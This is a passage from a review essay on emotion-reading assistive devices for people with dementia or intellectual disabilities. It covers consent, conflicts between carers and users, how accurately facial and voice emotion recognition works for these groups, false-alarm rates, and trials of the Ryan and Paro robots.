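Meng and colleagues suggest that software should relax or tighten its protections as the user changes, guided by doctors' assessments and by signals such as slow replies or expressions of frustration. This would suit a progressive illness better than fixed settings. But a user who doesn't want the software to read their emotions might have to allow it to get fewer restrictions. Meng and colleagues also suggest letting users mark the decisions they consider their own, which avoids that problem.

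### People with intellectual disabilities

Most people in Meng and colleagues' study had presumably spent decades running their own lives, but many people with intellectual disabilities have had others decide for them since childhood and may have had little practice saying no.

Researchers have recently begun to study how people with intellectual disabilities use assistants themselves. In *I Can Do It*, Nadeeshani, Johnstone and colleagues (2026) gave Google and Amazon voice assistants with screens to 17 adults with intellectual disabilities and four support workers for eight weeks, at five sites of an Australian disability service. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) is a long-term case study of voice-assistant use in Down's syndrome. A Washington State University dissertation, *Leveraging AI Chatbots to Empower Students with Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities* (2026), examined a customised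 version of ChatGPT that helps students learn Microsoft Teams. These studies cover general-purpose tools, and asking Alexa for a song is very different from agreeing to let a camera infer your mood. Nobody seems to have tested how well people with intellectual disabilities understand a request for that kind of consent, or which explanations help.

The assistants may also be biased towards treating these users as less capable than they are. According to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026), researchers at Special Olympics International and Oregon State University asked five popular AI models, including ChatGPT and Claude, for stories about people with and without intellectual disabilities. The models consistently portrayed those with disabilities as dependent, childlike and in need of supervision. Writing a story is different from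 advising a user, so this doesn't show how a chatbot would treat a disabled person who talks to it. But a chatbot with the same bias might talk down to her or refer her decisions to a carer if it knew her diagnosis, so she has a reason to want control over whether it knows.

### Consent to a device that reads emotion

Suppose a woman in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease is considering a bedside device. It uses a camera to estimate whether she is distressed, speaks soothingly if she is, and sends a message to her son, Tom. She has three decisions to make, because she might accept the camera and the voice but not want Tom to be told anything. If she were asked only whether she wanted the device, a yes wouldn't show that she objected to the messages.

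A demonstration would probably explain more than a form. She could frown at the camera, see the message that reaches Tom's phone, and then say in her own words what he will learn about her. *Ethical Use of Assistive Technology for Adolescents with Cognitive Disabilities* (2026) recommends pictures, multimedia explanations and repeated chances to ask questions. Someone other than the seller or the device itself should ask whether she wants the device. A friendly voice that says "Shall I stay and keep you company?" puts pressure on anyone who dislikes being rude, especially someone who finds it hard to be wary of others. The people Köhler and colleagues consulted opposed nudging people with dementia into choosing a device, because they feared manipulation.

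She may forget the conversation by the next morning. EU law requires notice only by the first exposure, so reminders would have to come from good practice, perhaps a light that shows when the camera is on and a card beside it. But reminders can make people hold back. One man in Meng and colleagues' study said he didn't "dare to say everything" because the app announced it was recording. A useful card would be concrete: "This camera looks at your face. It tells Tom if you seem upset. Press here to stop it." If the card upsets her every time she reads it, either the wording is bad or she doesn't want the camera.

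After the initial agreement, her carers would look for continuing assent, meaning willingness that she shows at the time, even if she could no longer give full legal consent. She might greet the device or turn it towards her when she sits down. She might refuse by turning the camera to the wall, hanging a cardigan over it, or falling silent when the light comes on. Such signs are ambiguous. Some of the autistic patients in Imbiriba and colleagues' study couldn't tolerate a wristband, and a person who pulls one off may object to the monitoring or may just have itchy skin. In both cases the sensible response is to stop and find out why. *Ethical Use of Assistive Technology for Adolescents with Cognitive Disabilities*, a review with no formal selection criteria, offers arguments more than evidence, but it soundly argues that a teenager who finds a behaviour-regulating wearable intrusive hasn't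 really consented unless he can say no without punishment.

Unlike a walking frame, an emotion-reading device may calm a user who is angry about its camera before anyone hears her objection. Kelly and colleagues report that the Supreme Court considers sedatives relevant when they could suppress a person's objections to confinement, and a soothing voice deserves similar suspicion. When the device may be causing the distress, it should pause and call a person.

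She can also leave advance instructions. The UN committee supports these and says the person should decide when they take effect, without waiting for someone to find that she lacks mental capacity. Köhler and colleagues recommend extending such planning to assistive devices, including who may turn them off. But they note that she would have to foresee both her own future and what the device does. Her instructions would last longer if they described purposes rather than products. "Tell Tom if I seem to be in pain, but not if I seem sad" would still make sense after a manufacturer replaced the camera with something else.

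### When a caregiver wants monitoring and the user does not

Suppose she refuses and Tom, who lives two hours away, wants the alerts anyway. Such disagreements are common. Köhler and colleagues cite one study in which people with dementia put autonomy first while relatives focused on safety, and a review in which relatives would rather coerce a person into using a device than accept the risk. They also consulted 13 people, who all leaned towards autonomy. Only two of the 13 had dementia, and neither attended the session where participants discussed who may switch off a device that the user refuses.

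Relatives' fears are reasonable. One of the most serious is the title of a 2026 study of parents' views on technology for adults with intellectual disabilities, *What's going to happen after I'm gone?* But these fears don't show whose interests the monitoring serves. Participants in Köhler and colleagues' study asked whether safety devices are for people with dementia or for their caregivers. If the alerts are mainly to let Tom sleep, he can ask his mother to accept them as a favour, and she is free to refuse. They might then agree on a nightly phone call, a button, or a sensor that reports only falls and only to people she has chosen.

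Tom might say that without the camera she will have to move into a care home. The UN committee lists threats among the signs of undue influence, and this could be one. It could also be true, since she can refuse the camera but can't oblige him to sit up with her every night. In that case, she needs to know it before she decides. The important questions are whether he has tried the alternatives and whether she can discuss the decision with someone who has no stake in it.

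Secretly installing the device would give Tom what he wants, but his mother can't consent, even tacitly, to something she doesn't know about. Giving him control of the settings is a milder form of the same problem. The app that required a relative's face scan took away a man's control over his own reminders without any check of what he could manage. A fairer design would have an off switch that his mother could use without anyone's approval, and would tell Tom when the device is off so that he doesn't take the lack of messages to mean she is calm. Most people would still want someone to override her if she were about to walk into traffic, but an estimate that she seems sad is not that kind of emergency.

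### A choice that the user forgets

The hardest cases come when her wishes change. Suppose she agreed to the camera in June, after a good explanation. In November she doesn't remember this, finds an unfamiliar camera pointing at her bed, and covers it with a towel. Her choice in June was better informed, but in November she is the one lying awake in front of the camera. The UN committee's principles favour letting her cover it, because a person may end support at any time. Advance instructions are meant for periods when she can't communicate her wishes, and she communicated them by covering the camera. But if her hip hurts that night, nobody will get a message.

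The reverse case is no easier. She refused in June, and by November she hardly speaks but smiles at the device. She may like its blue light and not know that it reports on her. Under a cautious rule, staff would turn the device off if she refused it now, but her present contentment would not be enough reason to turn it on against her earlier wishes. This rule leads to less monitoring, and its mistakes leave some people's pain undetected, so staff would need to check on them in person more often.

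Forgetting also weakens the half of Perske's argument that says people learn from taking risks. A young man who gets lost in Stockholm may do better next week, but a woman who can't remember a bad night learns nothing from it. Perske's point about dignity still applies to her. Even so, the case for letting people take risks is stronger for someone with a stable intellectual disability who is learning to live alone than for someone with advanced dementia.

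Eventually Tom's mother may give no clear sign of whether she wants the camera. Others must then act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, and often Tom, who wanted the camera all along, will be the one interpreting. He may sincerely conclude that she would have wanted it too. The committee requires a way for third parties to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes, but if Tom is wrong, someone else would have to notice, because his mother can't tell them.

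## How accurately devices read emotion in people with cognitive disabilities

If Tom's mother can no longer say how she feels, a device that reads her emotions accurately would be very useful. But the device can go wrong in three ways. Suppose she smiles out of embarrassment because she has forgotten a visitor's name. The device may miss the smile, or detect the movement but label it as disgust. It may also recognise the smile but wrongly report that she is happy.

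Published accuracy figures rarely include the error of reading an embarrassed smile as happiness. Researchers usually compare the software's output with the expression they asked someone to pose, or with the opinions of people who watched a recording. If the viewers also mistook the smile for happiness, the software's wrong answer would count as correct.

### Expressions the software misses

Software for reading faces usually begins by finding landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. In 2019 Babak Taati and others reported that this step worked less well on people with dementia, even when they faced the camera. Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues then tested seven landmark detectors on pictures of 86 older adults, 42 of whom had dementia and lived in care homes, in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection* (2019). They counted a detection as successful if its typical error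 was at most 5% of the face's diagonal. All seven detectors did worse on people with dementia. One succeeded with 92% of the pictures of cognitively healthy people but 70% of the pictures of people with dementia. The differences were largest around the mouth, eyes and nose, which pain detectors rely on.

Asgarian and colleagues then retrained four detectors on pictures from this group, testing them on someone whose pictures they had left out of the training. They concluded that retraining generally helps both groups but doesn't reduce the gap between them. The individual results were more mixed, with the gap shrinking from about 20 percentage points to 6 for one detector and growing from 8 to 12 for another.

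These detectors are now old, but a recent audit still found larger errors for older people. *Auditing Demographic Bias in Facial Landmark Detection for Fair Human-Robot Interaction* (Parte, Valle and colleagues, 2026) reports that head position and image resolution affected errors far more than a person's age, race or gender. After accounting for head position and resolution, differences by race and gender disappeared, but the age difference remained. Moving the camera might therefore help more than changing the model when an assistant is mounted above a sink, where people look down.

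Software can also find a face perfectly well and still miss a faint or late expression. In *AI-Assisted Analysis of Spontaneous Affective Facial Responses for Cognitive Status Assessment*, 60 people in Taiwan watched short films while software looked for a fitting reaction. Each group had 20 people:

| Film | Healthy | Mild impairment | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, 14 seconds | 13 | 4 | 0 |
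| Cheerful, 52 seconds | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| Sad, 48 seconds | 12 | 1 | 1 |

The software classified almost everyone else with mild impairment or dementia as neutral. A care assistant using it would have reported that the sad film left 19 of the 20 people with dementia unmoved. Some may have been unmoved, particularly if they couldn't follow the film or hear it well. Others may have felt sad but not shown it, or shown it for less than the two seconds the software needed to count a reaction. Nobody asked the participants what they felt, so the study can't show which of them were sad.

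The study also reports that reactions came later in the impaired groups. But the researchers recorded anyone who never reacted to a film as reacting one second after it ended, so the averages mix slow reactions with absent ones. A better hint that some people need more time is that four people with dementia reacted to the longer cheerful film, while none had reacted to the shorter one. An assistant that checks a user's face for only a few seconds after each prompt would miss such late reactions.

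### Older faces with the wrong label

The clearest recent evidence of mislabelling concerns age. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five freely available models on 2,052 posed photographs of 171 adults aged 19 to 80. Every model scored lower on the oldest group, aged 69 and over, than on the youngest, with gaps of 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. The best model scored 92.0% on the youngest group and 78.2% on the oldest.

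The kind of mistake a model made depended on its training data. The two models trained on AffectNet, a large collection of internet photographs, labelled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62% of the time. The other three, trained on a smaller collection called RAF-DB, did much better on neutral faces but often missed fear, disgust and anger.

Older faces are harder for people to read too. Human raters were 8.6 points less accurate on them, and older raters had no advantage. But the models' losses on particular expressions were far larger, as these changes in accuracy from young to older faces show:

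| Who judged the faces | Neutral | Fear | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | −11.3 | −1.9 | −13.1 | −11.4 | −12.8 | −1.1 |
| AffectNet models | −60.7 | 0.0 | −1.3 | +2.2 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| RAF-DB models | −9.7 | −37.3 | −30.5 | −18.7 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

Misreading neutral faces is an especially serious problem for a device that runs all day, because most of the faces it records will be at rest. In a care home, a model trained on AffectNet might label a resident with a neutral face as sad throughout breakfast, a nap and an afternoon of television.

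Wang also tried to find out where in the models the problem lies. These models first turn a photograph into a long list of numbers that describe the face, and their last layer turns those numbers into a label such as "sad". Wang kept the earlier layers unchanged and fitted a new last layer on photographs of 36 people. The models were 11 to 21 points less accurate on older faces than on young ones when those 36 people were young, but the gap shrank to 4 points or less when they were older. Using 18 of each gave most of the same benefit.

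The models had evidently detected the differences between older people's expressions but misclassified the expressions. This is encouraging, because refitting one layer takes little computation and few photographs. But Wang used the same photograph collection for fitting and testing, with the same lighting and plain background. The experiment therefore doesn't show that refitting would work in somebody's bedroom, or why the original last layers work badly. The age gap hardly varied among the three RAF-DB models, although the largest was seven times the size of the smallest.

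Wang's figures also come from posed photographs of adults, not from a test of people with dementia. Someone posing an angry face for a photographer knows what expression to make and holds it still. An angry person with dementia may do neither, so the figures could well overstate the accuracy for this group.

One likely reason for these mistakes is that developers have had few older or disabled people's faces to train their systems on. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*, examined 26 widely used collections of faces, voices, body movements and bodily signals from 1,121 people. Where the creators gave an average age, it was almost always between 20 and 30. Most collections didn't mention disability or mental health, and some included only healthy people by design. One team left out introverts and people with unstable moods because its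 technology had trouble with their signals. Such exclusions raise a system's measured accuracy but make it less useful to the people left out.

Changing what the software is trained to recognise may also help. Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, recorded people doing memory and attention exercises with a virtual assistant that a researcher secretly controlled. One group was made up of students and other young adults, and the other of older adults, some with mild cognitive impairment. Models trained to recognise emotion labels from the faces, voices and words of one age group did no better than chance on the other. Models that instead estimated things like whether an event was unexpected, or whether the person could cope with it, stayed above chance.

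Performing above chance is a weak standard, and the labels used to measure accuracy came from trained observers rather than the participants. Still, an estimate that someone can't cope with an exercise is more useful to an assistant than the label "frustrated", because the assistant can offer an easier exercise.

### Intellectual disability and the value of knowing the person

Few studies have tested emotion recognition directly on people with cognitive disabilities. Gerbaudo-González, Condorí-Fernández and colleagues (2026) found only 11 studies for their review, *AI-based emotion recognition in dementia through facial expression*. For intellectual disability, the most informative study is *Assessing the Efficacy of Deep Learning Approaches for Facial Expression Recognition*, by Gaya-Morey, Ramis and colleagues (2024). They trained 12 neural networks on five standard collections of faces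 to recognise happiness, sadness and anger. On a general test of 210 photographs, almost all the networks scored above 80% in most runs. On videos of 12 people with intellectual disabilities, every network scored below 55%.

The researchers then trained the networks on the disabled participants themselves. The results depended on how they divided the videos between training and testing:

| What the network had already seen | Result |
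|---|---|
| Only other people with intellectual disabilities | Almost all networks below 50%, about as bad as before |
| Other clips of the same person | Considerably more accurate |
| Other clips of the same person showing the same expression | Similar accuracy, with fewer of the rarer expressions neglected |
| Other frames from the same clip | Highest accuracy, probably inflated |

Dividing the data by person shows how well a device would work when first used by a new person. A network trained on 11 or fewer disabled people evidently learned little that applied to the next one, so there may be no typical "disabled face" for developers to collect. Dividing by clip is closer to how the device would perform after spending some time learning about its user. We learn very little from dividing by frame, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The study of autistic pupils had a similar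 flaw, because its stretches of sensor data overlapped.

These results favour personal calibration, or adjusting the software to one user with labelled examples of that user's expressions, but they probably exaggerate its benefit. Each participant made only two recordings, one while seeing pleasant material and one while seeing unpleasant material. A network could therefore do well partly by learning that a participant's pleasant session had brighter light or a different camera angle. It would be fairer to train the network on recordings from one month and test it on recordings made the next month in another room.

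Calibration also requires someone to say what each expression means. A person with a mild disability may be able to do this themselves. For people who can't answer, a caregiver usually has to do it, and caregivers are often unsure. Gaya-Morey and colleagues describe an earlier study in which software classified the states of two people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities as pleasure, displeasure or neutral during ordinary care. The best accuracy was 62.4% for one person and 69.3% for the other, even though the system was built for these two people and used rules from experts such as their caregivers. The caregivers found the recordings hard to label, and each person's behavior was not always consistent.

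If a woman grimaces from stomach ache and her caregiver takes it for pleasure, software calibrated to the caregiver's interpretations will make the same mistake. A higher accuracy score would then mean only that the software matched those interpretations more often. The software might still be useful as a substitute for the caregiver at night, but it couldn't correct the caregiver's mistakes.

Devices read emotion more accurately in some groups than in others. Gaya-Morey and colleagues cite a system that averaged 91.4% accuracy on the spontaneous expressions of children with Down's syndrome, whose expressions may resemble those of people without disabilities. A single accuracy figure for "intellectual disability" would hide this difference.

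### Voices and language models

A voice-based system doesn't depend on camera angles and might help someone whose face barely moves. *DementiaBank-Emotion* (Jeong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the first collection of Alzheimer's speech in which several raters labelled the emotions. It contains 1,492 utterances by 54 people with Alzheimer's disease and 54 healthy people, all describing the same drawing of a chaotic kitchen. The collection can be used to build and test voice systems, but the paper doesn't test one. Some of the researchers are on the team developing Paul's companion robot.

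Human raters often disagreed about the emotion in the patients' speech, even though they included clinical nursing researchers. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they began at 0.09, rose to 0.31 after a workshop on difficult cases, and then slipped to 0.23. Agreement about the healthy speakers was also only 0.25, so much of the difficulty comes from labelling emotion in any natural speech. But raters could not settle on a label for 137 of the 752 utterances by people with Alzheimer's disease, compared with nine of 740 by healthy people. Most of the utterances left without a settled label were flat and gave few clues to the speaker's emotion.

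Sadness may be particularly easy to miss. Healthy speakers' pitch dropped by about three and a half semitones when they sounded sad, while the pitch of people with Alzheimer's disease hardly changed. The comparison uses only five utterances from one group and 15 from the other, so it is weak evidence. If the difference is real, software that relies on a drop in pitch to detect sadness would classify these speakers' sadness as calm.

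In other respects, the people with Alzheimer's disease sounded more emotional than the healthy speakers. Raters heard emotion in 16.9% of the patients' labelled utterances and 5.7% of the healthy speakers'. Part of this difference may come from the rating method, which counted ties between "neutral" and an emotion as the emotion. Such ties happen more easily with five raters, as the patients had, than with the three who rated the healthy speakers. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that someone with a still face has little to express.

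Systems that read emotion from a user's words also need an accurate transcript. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) describes the trouble speech software has transcribing these speakers.

Multimodal language models, which process video and sound as well as text, might do better because they can combine a person's facial expression with what the person said and what had just happened. *MME-Emotion* (2025) uses public video collections to test how well such models recognise emotions and reason about them. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and names variation between people and situations as a central challenge. No test of these models on people with cognitive disabilities seems to have appeared, and a high score on ordinary videos is weak evidence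 of how accurately they would read emotion in this group. Older people have also had little attention. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) tried existing face, text and smile models and ran into several difficulties.

### Expressions that do not match the feeling

Better cameras, training data and models would reduce the mistakes described so far, but they would not help when the software labels an expression correctly and the person feels something else.

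Psychologists disagree about how reliably facial movements show emotion. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence for inferring emotions from facial movements and found the movements to be unreliable signals. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019), they accept that software may detect the movements but deny that it detects what the movements mean psychologically. This criticism would apply even to software that detected the movements perfectly.

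In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Other people judged the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces therefore do carry information about feelings. But a pattern found across tens of thousands of videos can be too weak to establish what one person feels at a given moment. The pattern may also differ in someone whose illness has changed their facial expressions.

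Some neurological conditions disrupt the link between expression and feeling much more severely. In pseudobulbar affect, brain damage causes bouts of crying or laughing that the person can't control and that don't match what they feel, or are out of proportion to it. *PRISM*, a study of how common the symptoms are, lists stroke, traumatic brain injury and Alzheimer's disease among the causes. People with these conditions are among the main intended users of affect-sensitive assistants.

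Estimates of how common pseudobulbar affect is vary widely. *Pseudobulbar Affect Mimicking Depression* gives a range from 5% to well over 50%, depending on the underlying condition and how researchers define the problem. *Pseudobulbar Affect Presenting as Hypomania* cites rates of about 17.5% among nursing-home residents with neurological conditions and one in eight among people six months after a stroke. Charron and Espiridion (2025), in *Pseudobulbar Affect Among Patients With Dementia*, say researchers have largely neglected it in dementia.

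Suppose a man who has had a stroke bursts into tears whenever his granddaughter visits. He is delighted to see her and embarrassed by the crying. Software that detects tears, a crumpled face and sobbing has identified his expression correctly, and nearly any observer would agree. If the assistant then tells him in a soft voice that it understands he is sad, it makes his embarrassment worse. If it reports his "sadness" to a nurse every week, she may begin to suspect depression, which doctors already confuse with this kind of involuntary crying.

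A nurse can't safely ignore crying in a patient with pseudobulbar affect. His tears may exaggerate a real feeling, and people with the condition also have higher rates of psychiatric disorders. To tell whether the crying reflects real distress, she would need to ask him or learn what his mood is like between bouts.

Milder mismatches between expression and feeling are common in ordinary conversation. Jeong and colleagues noticed that people with Alzheimer's disease often laughed to save face when they struggled to describe a drawing. One woman laughed as she said "well the poor mother's a-doin' dishes". The raters agreed that this was helpless laughter and labelled it as sadness, whereas a simple laughter detector would have labelled it as joy.

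The disability can also directly affect the signals a device reads. In *AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis for Early and Differential Diagnosis of Dementia*, software estimated valence (pleasantness) and arousal from the faces of 64 people watching and listening to the same material. Using only those estimates, another model distinguished people with dementia from healthy people with 73.6% accuracy. An assistant's low reading for pleasantness may therefore partly reflect the illness, even though people will take it as a sign of mood.

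### How many alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can give mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a device checks a resident 2,000 times and she is distressed in 5% of those checks, or 100. Its sensitivity is 85%, so it detects the distress in 85 of them. Its specificity is also 85%, which means that it correctly stays silent in 85% of the other 1,900 checks and raises a false alarm in the remaining 285. The share of alarms that are false is

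285 / (285 + 85) ≈ 77%.

A manufacturer could truthfully describe this device as 85% accurate. At one check a minute, it would raise 370 alarms in about 33 hours, 285 of them false, and staff would soon stop responding. It would also miss the user's distress in 15 of the 100 checks when she was distressed.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. In each of these cases the sensitivity is still 85%:

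| Case | Checks with distress | Specificity | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device above | 5% | 85% | 77% |
| Much better at recognising calm | 5% | 98% | 31% |
| Used only when staff suspect a problem | 30% | 85% | 29% |
| Misreads 62% of calm faces | 5% | 38% | 93% |

The last case uses the AffectNet models' error rate on older people's neutral faces. The third helps explain why a pain app that staff open when they are worried has an easier task than a camera that monitors everyone all the time.

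Raising an alarm only after two positive checks in a row filters out random errors, such as those caused by a passing shadow, but not errors that recur because the software misreads a particular person. A woman whose mouth turns down at rest will look just as sad to the software a minute or an hour later. If errors were independent, the second check would cut the share of alarms that are false from 77% to about 37%, but they usually aren't.

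The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the assistant does in response. If it speaks a little more slowly, the user loses almost nothing. Mistakenly telling the user's daughter that the user is distressed could do more harm, so the assistant should need much stronger evidence before sending that message.

### Ways to reduce the mistakes

The best-supported remedy is to compare each person with their own baseline. The experienced raters in Jeong and colleagues' study said they listened for changes from each speaker's usual pitch, speed and tone. The Taiwanese software recorded each person's relaxed face for five seconds, then looked for changes from it. This should help the woman whose mouth turns down at rest. A general standard for a neutral face may also fit these users poorly. *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults* (Miyayama, Sekiguchi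 and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly less movement around the upper lip in people with lower cognitive scores, even when they were only looking at a cross on a screen. The study had only 45 participants across two groups and did not correct for testing many facial movements, so the difference may be due to chance.

The accuracy of a personal baseline depends on how the person feels when it is recorded. If a man already has constant toothache, the software will treat his pained face as normal and report a problem only when the pain gets worse or, wrongly, when it stops. Staff would need to check that he is comfortable before recording the baseline, and repeat it from time to time because dementia changes people's faces over the years.

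Context can settle what a facial expression leaves unclear. Knowing that the man with the stroke has pseudobulbar affect, and that his granddaughter has just walked in, is more useful than a sharper image of his tears. Designers could also have the device report what it observed without naming a feeling. If it reports "He cried for two minutes when a visitor arrived" instead of "He is sad," a nurse who knows him can draw her own conclusion, and he or his family can dispute the report more easily.

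Many users can answer questions about how they feel. Even someone with moderate dementia may well be able to say whether anything hurts. "Does anything hurt?" is better than "You're sad, aren't you?", because a person who finds it hard to contradict others may agree to anything. The answers could also serve as labels for calibrating the device to the user's own account of their feelings. Questions shouldn't come too often, though, since a device that asks every ten minutes would soon annoy the user.

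If the emotion is still unclear, the software can withhold a label. The Taiwanese system labelled an image "uncertain" if its confidence was below 0.6. This only works if confidence matches accuracy, and Wang found that it often doesn't for older people. In the RAF-DB models, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points on young faces and 18 to 33 points on older ones. These models would sometimes give wrong labels with high confidence to older users, who most need the "uncertain" label. The AffectNet models' confidence was much closer to their accuracy overall, even though they often misread neutral faces. Developers therefore have to test the threshold on people like the intended users.

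How a device handles uncertain readings also matters. The Taiwanese software left uncertain images out when it counted signs of a reaction, so a face it couldn't read made a finding of "no reaction" more likely. That may be acceptable in a laboratory study, but in a care home, a device using the same rule would report residents as fine when it couldn't read their faces, and those with the least readable faces would get the fewest visits. A safer device would show staff how long it has been since its last usable reading of each resident, so that someone can check on that resident.

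## Whether emotional adaptation helps users

If an assistant correctly detects that a woman is sad, softens its voice, and she cheers up, the gentler voice may have helped because it came at the right moment. But she may also have enjoyed hearing any kind voice, having something new in the room, or meeting the researcher who brought it. If the assistant would have cheered her up just as much by speaking gently all day, it didn't need a camera to read her face.

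### The comparison that isolates adaptation

Researchers can separate these explanations by giving people the same device with emotional adaptation on and off. The "off" version should keep the face, the voice and the topics of conversation, and should still smile when it tells a joke. The two versions should differ only in whether the device's behaviour depends on its estimate of the user's feelings. Most studies make a different comparison:

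| Comparison | What a difference could come from |
|---|---|
| Device or usual care | Company, novelty, attention from researchers, expression, adaptation |
| Working robot or the same robot switched off | Movement, sound, response to touch |
| Expressive or blank-faced robot | Expression |
| Adaptive robot or an equally expressive one that doesn't adapt | Adaptation |

The version without emotional adaptation can also be unfairly bad. Researchers could keep the number of smiles equal by replaying the reactions that the robot gave to somebody else. This would test whether timing matters, but the robot would sometimes smile at someone who is crying, and the adaptive version could do better just by avoiding this. A care home is more likely to be choosing between an adaptive assistant and a sensible, friendly one, so a friendly script is the better comparison.

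### Ryan with emotion on and off

Abdollahi, Mahoor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Emotional Intelligence in Socially Assistive Robots for Older Adults*, came close to this comparison with Ryan, a talking robot with an animated face. Ten residents of an independent-living facility in Colorado, averaging 77 years old, each had six conversations of about 15 minutes over three weeks. Five had three sessions with the non-adaptive Ryan and then three with the adaptive one. The other five did the reverse, so that novelty wouldn't favor either version.

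A camera in Ryan's head took ten pictures a second, and a neural network classified each face as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The software took a weighted average of the last 30 scores, in which the newest counted 30 times as much as the oldest. Another program scored the user's words from −1 to +1, and the final estimate of the user's emotion was the average of the two scores. Ryan then chose from scripted replies, such as "I'm sorry to hear that!" when the estimate was negative. It also smiled back at users and looked compassionate when they seemed unhappy.

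One man of 91 said "I had fun" at the end of a session. His words scored +0.75 and his face −0.37, so the estimate was

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (−0.37) = 0.19,

which is mildly positive. He may have been polite about a dull conversation, but the network may also have misread him. Its developers first trained it on AffectNet, like the models that so often misread older people's neutral faces in Wang's test. They then retrained it on 44,000 pictures of people over 50, but the accuracy they report, about 80%, is for the training pictures themselves. Across the study, the network classified between a third and a half of users' expressions as negative, although users' mood ratings generally rose during the sessions.

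People gave slightly longer answers to the adaptive Ryan, averaging 4.11 words against 3.71 for the other version. The difference is statistically significant, but it is only about a tenth of the typical variation between answers. Users' faces and words were not significantly more positive with either version.

People also rated their mood from 0 to 10 before and after each session by choosing a face. Across all sessions, the median rose from 7 before to 9 after. Abdollahi and colleagues combined the two versions and report no comparison between them, so these ratings don't show whether adaptation contributed. People may have felt better because they had talked to Ryan, or because of the outing and the attention. Seven of the ten also had lower scores on a depression questionnaire at the end of the study, but by then everyone had used both versions, and there was no group without a robot.

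In the exit survey, participants gave an average of 4.57 out of 5 for Ryan's empathy towards them and 4.5 for feeling happier in its company. But they answered after meeting both versions, and most of the questions were about Ryan in general. The question about which version they preferred was rather leading, because it described one as having "smile and empathy" and the other as lacking them.

The larger problem is that the non-adaptive Ryan had no facial expressions, so the study tested expression and adaptation together. The extra half-word could come from either. Several participants commented on the smile. One woman liked Ryan when it smiled and found it "kind of crummy" when it didn't. A robot that smiled at fixed points in the script, without a camera, might have pleased her just as much. Four of the five researchers were also affiliated with DreamFace Technologies, which makes Ryan.

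Nine of the ten participants scored from 22 to 25 out of 30 on a cognitive test, in the range for mild impairment, and one scored 15, in the range for dementia. All ten were in independent living, and none took part because of an intellectual disability or a brain injury. Someone with severe dementia might get more from a sympathetic face than from the words, or might not notice the face, and this study can't show which.

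### Being liked and being helped

A person can enjoy a robot's company without being helped by it in any other way. A man may chat happily with it every morning and still not remember how to use his walker. Someone may also find COACH's prompts irritating but still wash his hands with their help.

Enjoyment is a benefit in itself. Fifteen pleasant minutes are good for a woman with dementia even if she forgets them by lunchtime and they don't reduce her medication. But emotional adaptation has to add something to the enjoyment that a simpler device already provides, because it usually requires a camera or microphone and can go wrong in ways that a fixed friendly manner can't.

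Measures of use have a similar weakness. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) draws partly on 9,328 interactions with voice assistants in studies of older adults with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners. A user who gives many commands may find the assistant useful, or may be repeating a command that it keeps getting wrong. The number of words users say to Ryan is ambiguous too, because people also talk more when correcting a misunderstanding.

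### Paro and the toy seal

Companion robots have had much larger trials. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned nine homes to a furry robot seal called Paro, ten to a plush toy (Paro with its robotic features disabled), and nine to usual care. Residents with either seal had it to themselves for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week for ten weeks. A research assistant followed a short script when handing over the seal and then left, so residents were less likely to be responding to the assistant's company.

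The researchers filmed residents before and during the sessions and coded how long they showed each behaviour. Staff also rated agitation on a scale from 14 to 70. The table gives the differences over the ten weeks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Outcome | Paro compared with toy | Paro compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 13.06 (9.06 to 17.05) | Not applicable |
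| Talking to the seal | 3.61 (0.81 to 6.40) | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | 0.79 (−0.15 to 1.74) | 1.12 (0.29 to 1.94) |
| Reduction in agitation, from video | 1.28 (−1.66 to 4.21) | 3.33 (0.86 to 5.79) |
| Agitation, rated by staff (negative is better) | −0.99 (−5.76 to 3.78) | −1.89 (−5.81 to 2.02) |

Paro clearly held people's attention better than the toy. People looked at it more, by 0.61 standard deviations (a medium-sized effect), and talked more, by 0.29 (a small one). The intervals for the differences in pleasure and agitation between Paro and the toy include zero, so the robotics may have added nothing on those measures. In the video data, Paro did better than usual care, but only by 0.20 standard deviations for pleasure and 0.12 for agitation. Staff ratings showed no clear difference, though many staff left the forms incomplete, which may have hidden a small effect.

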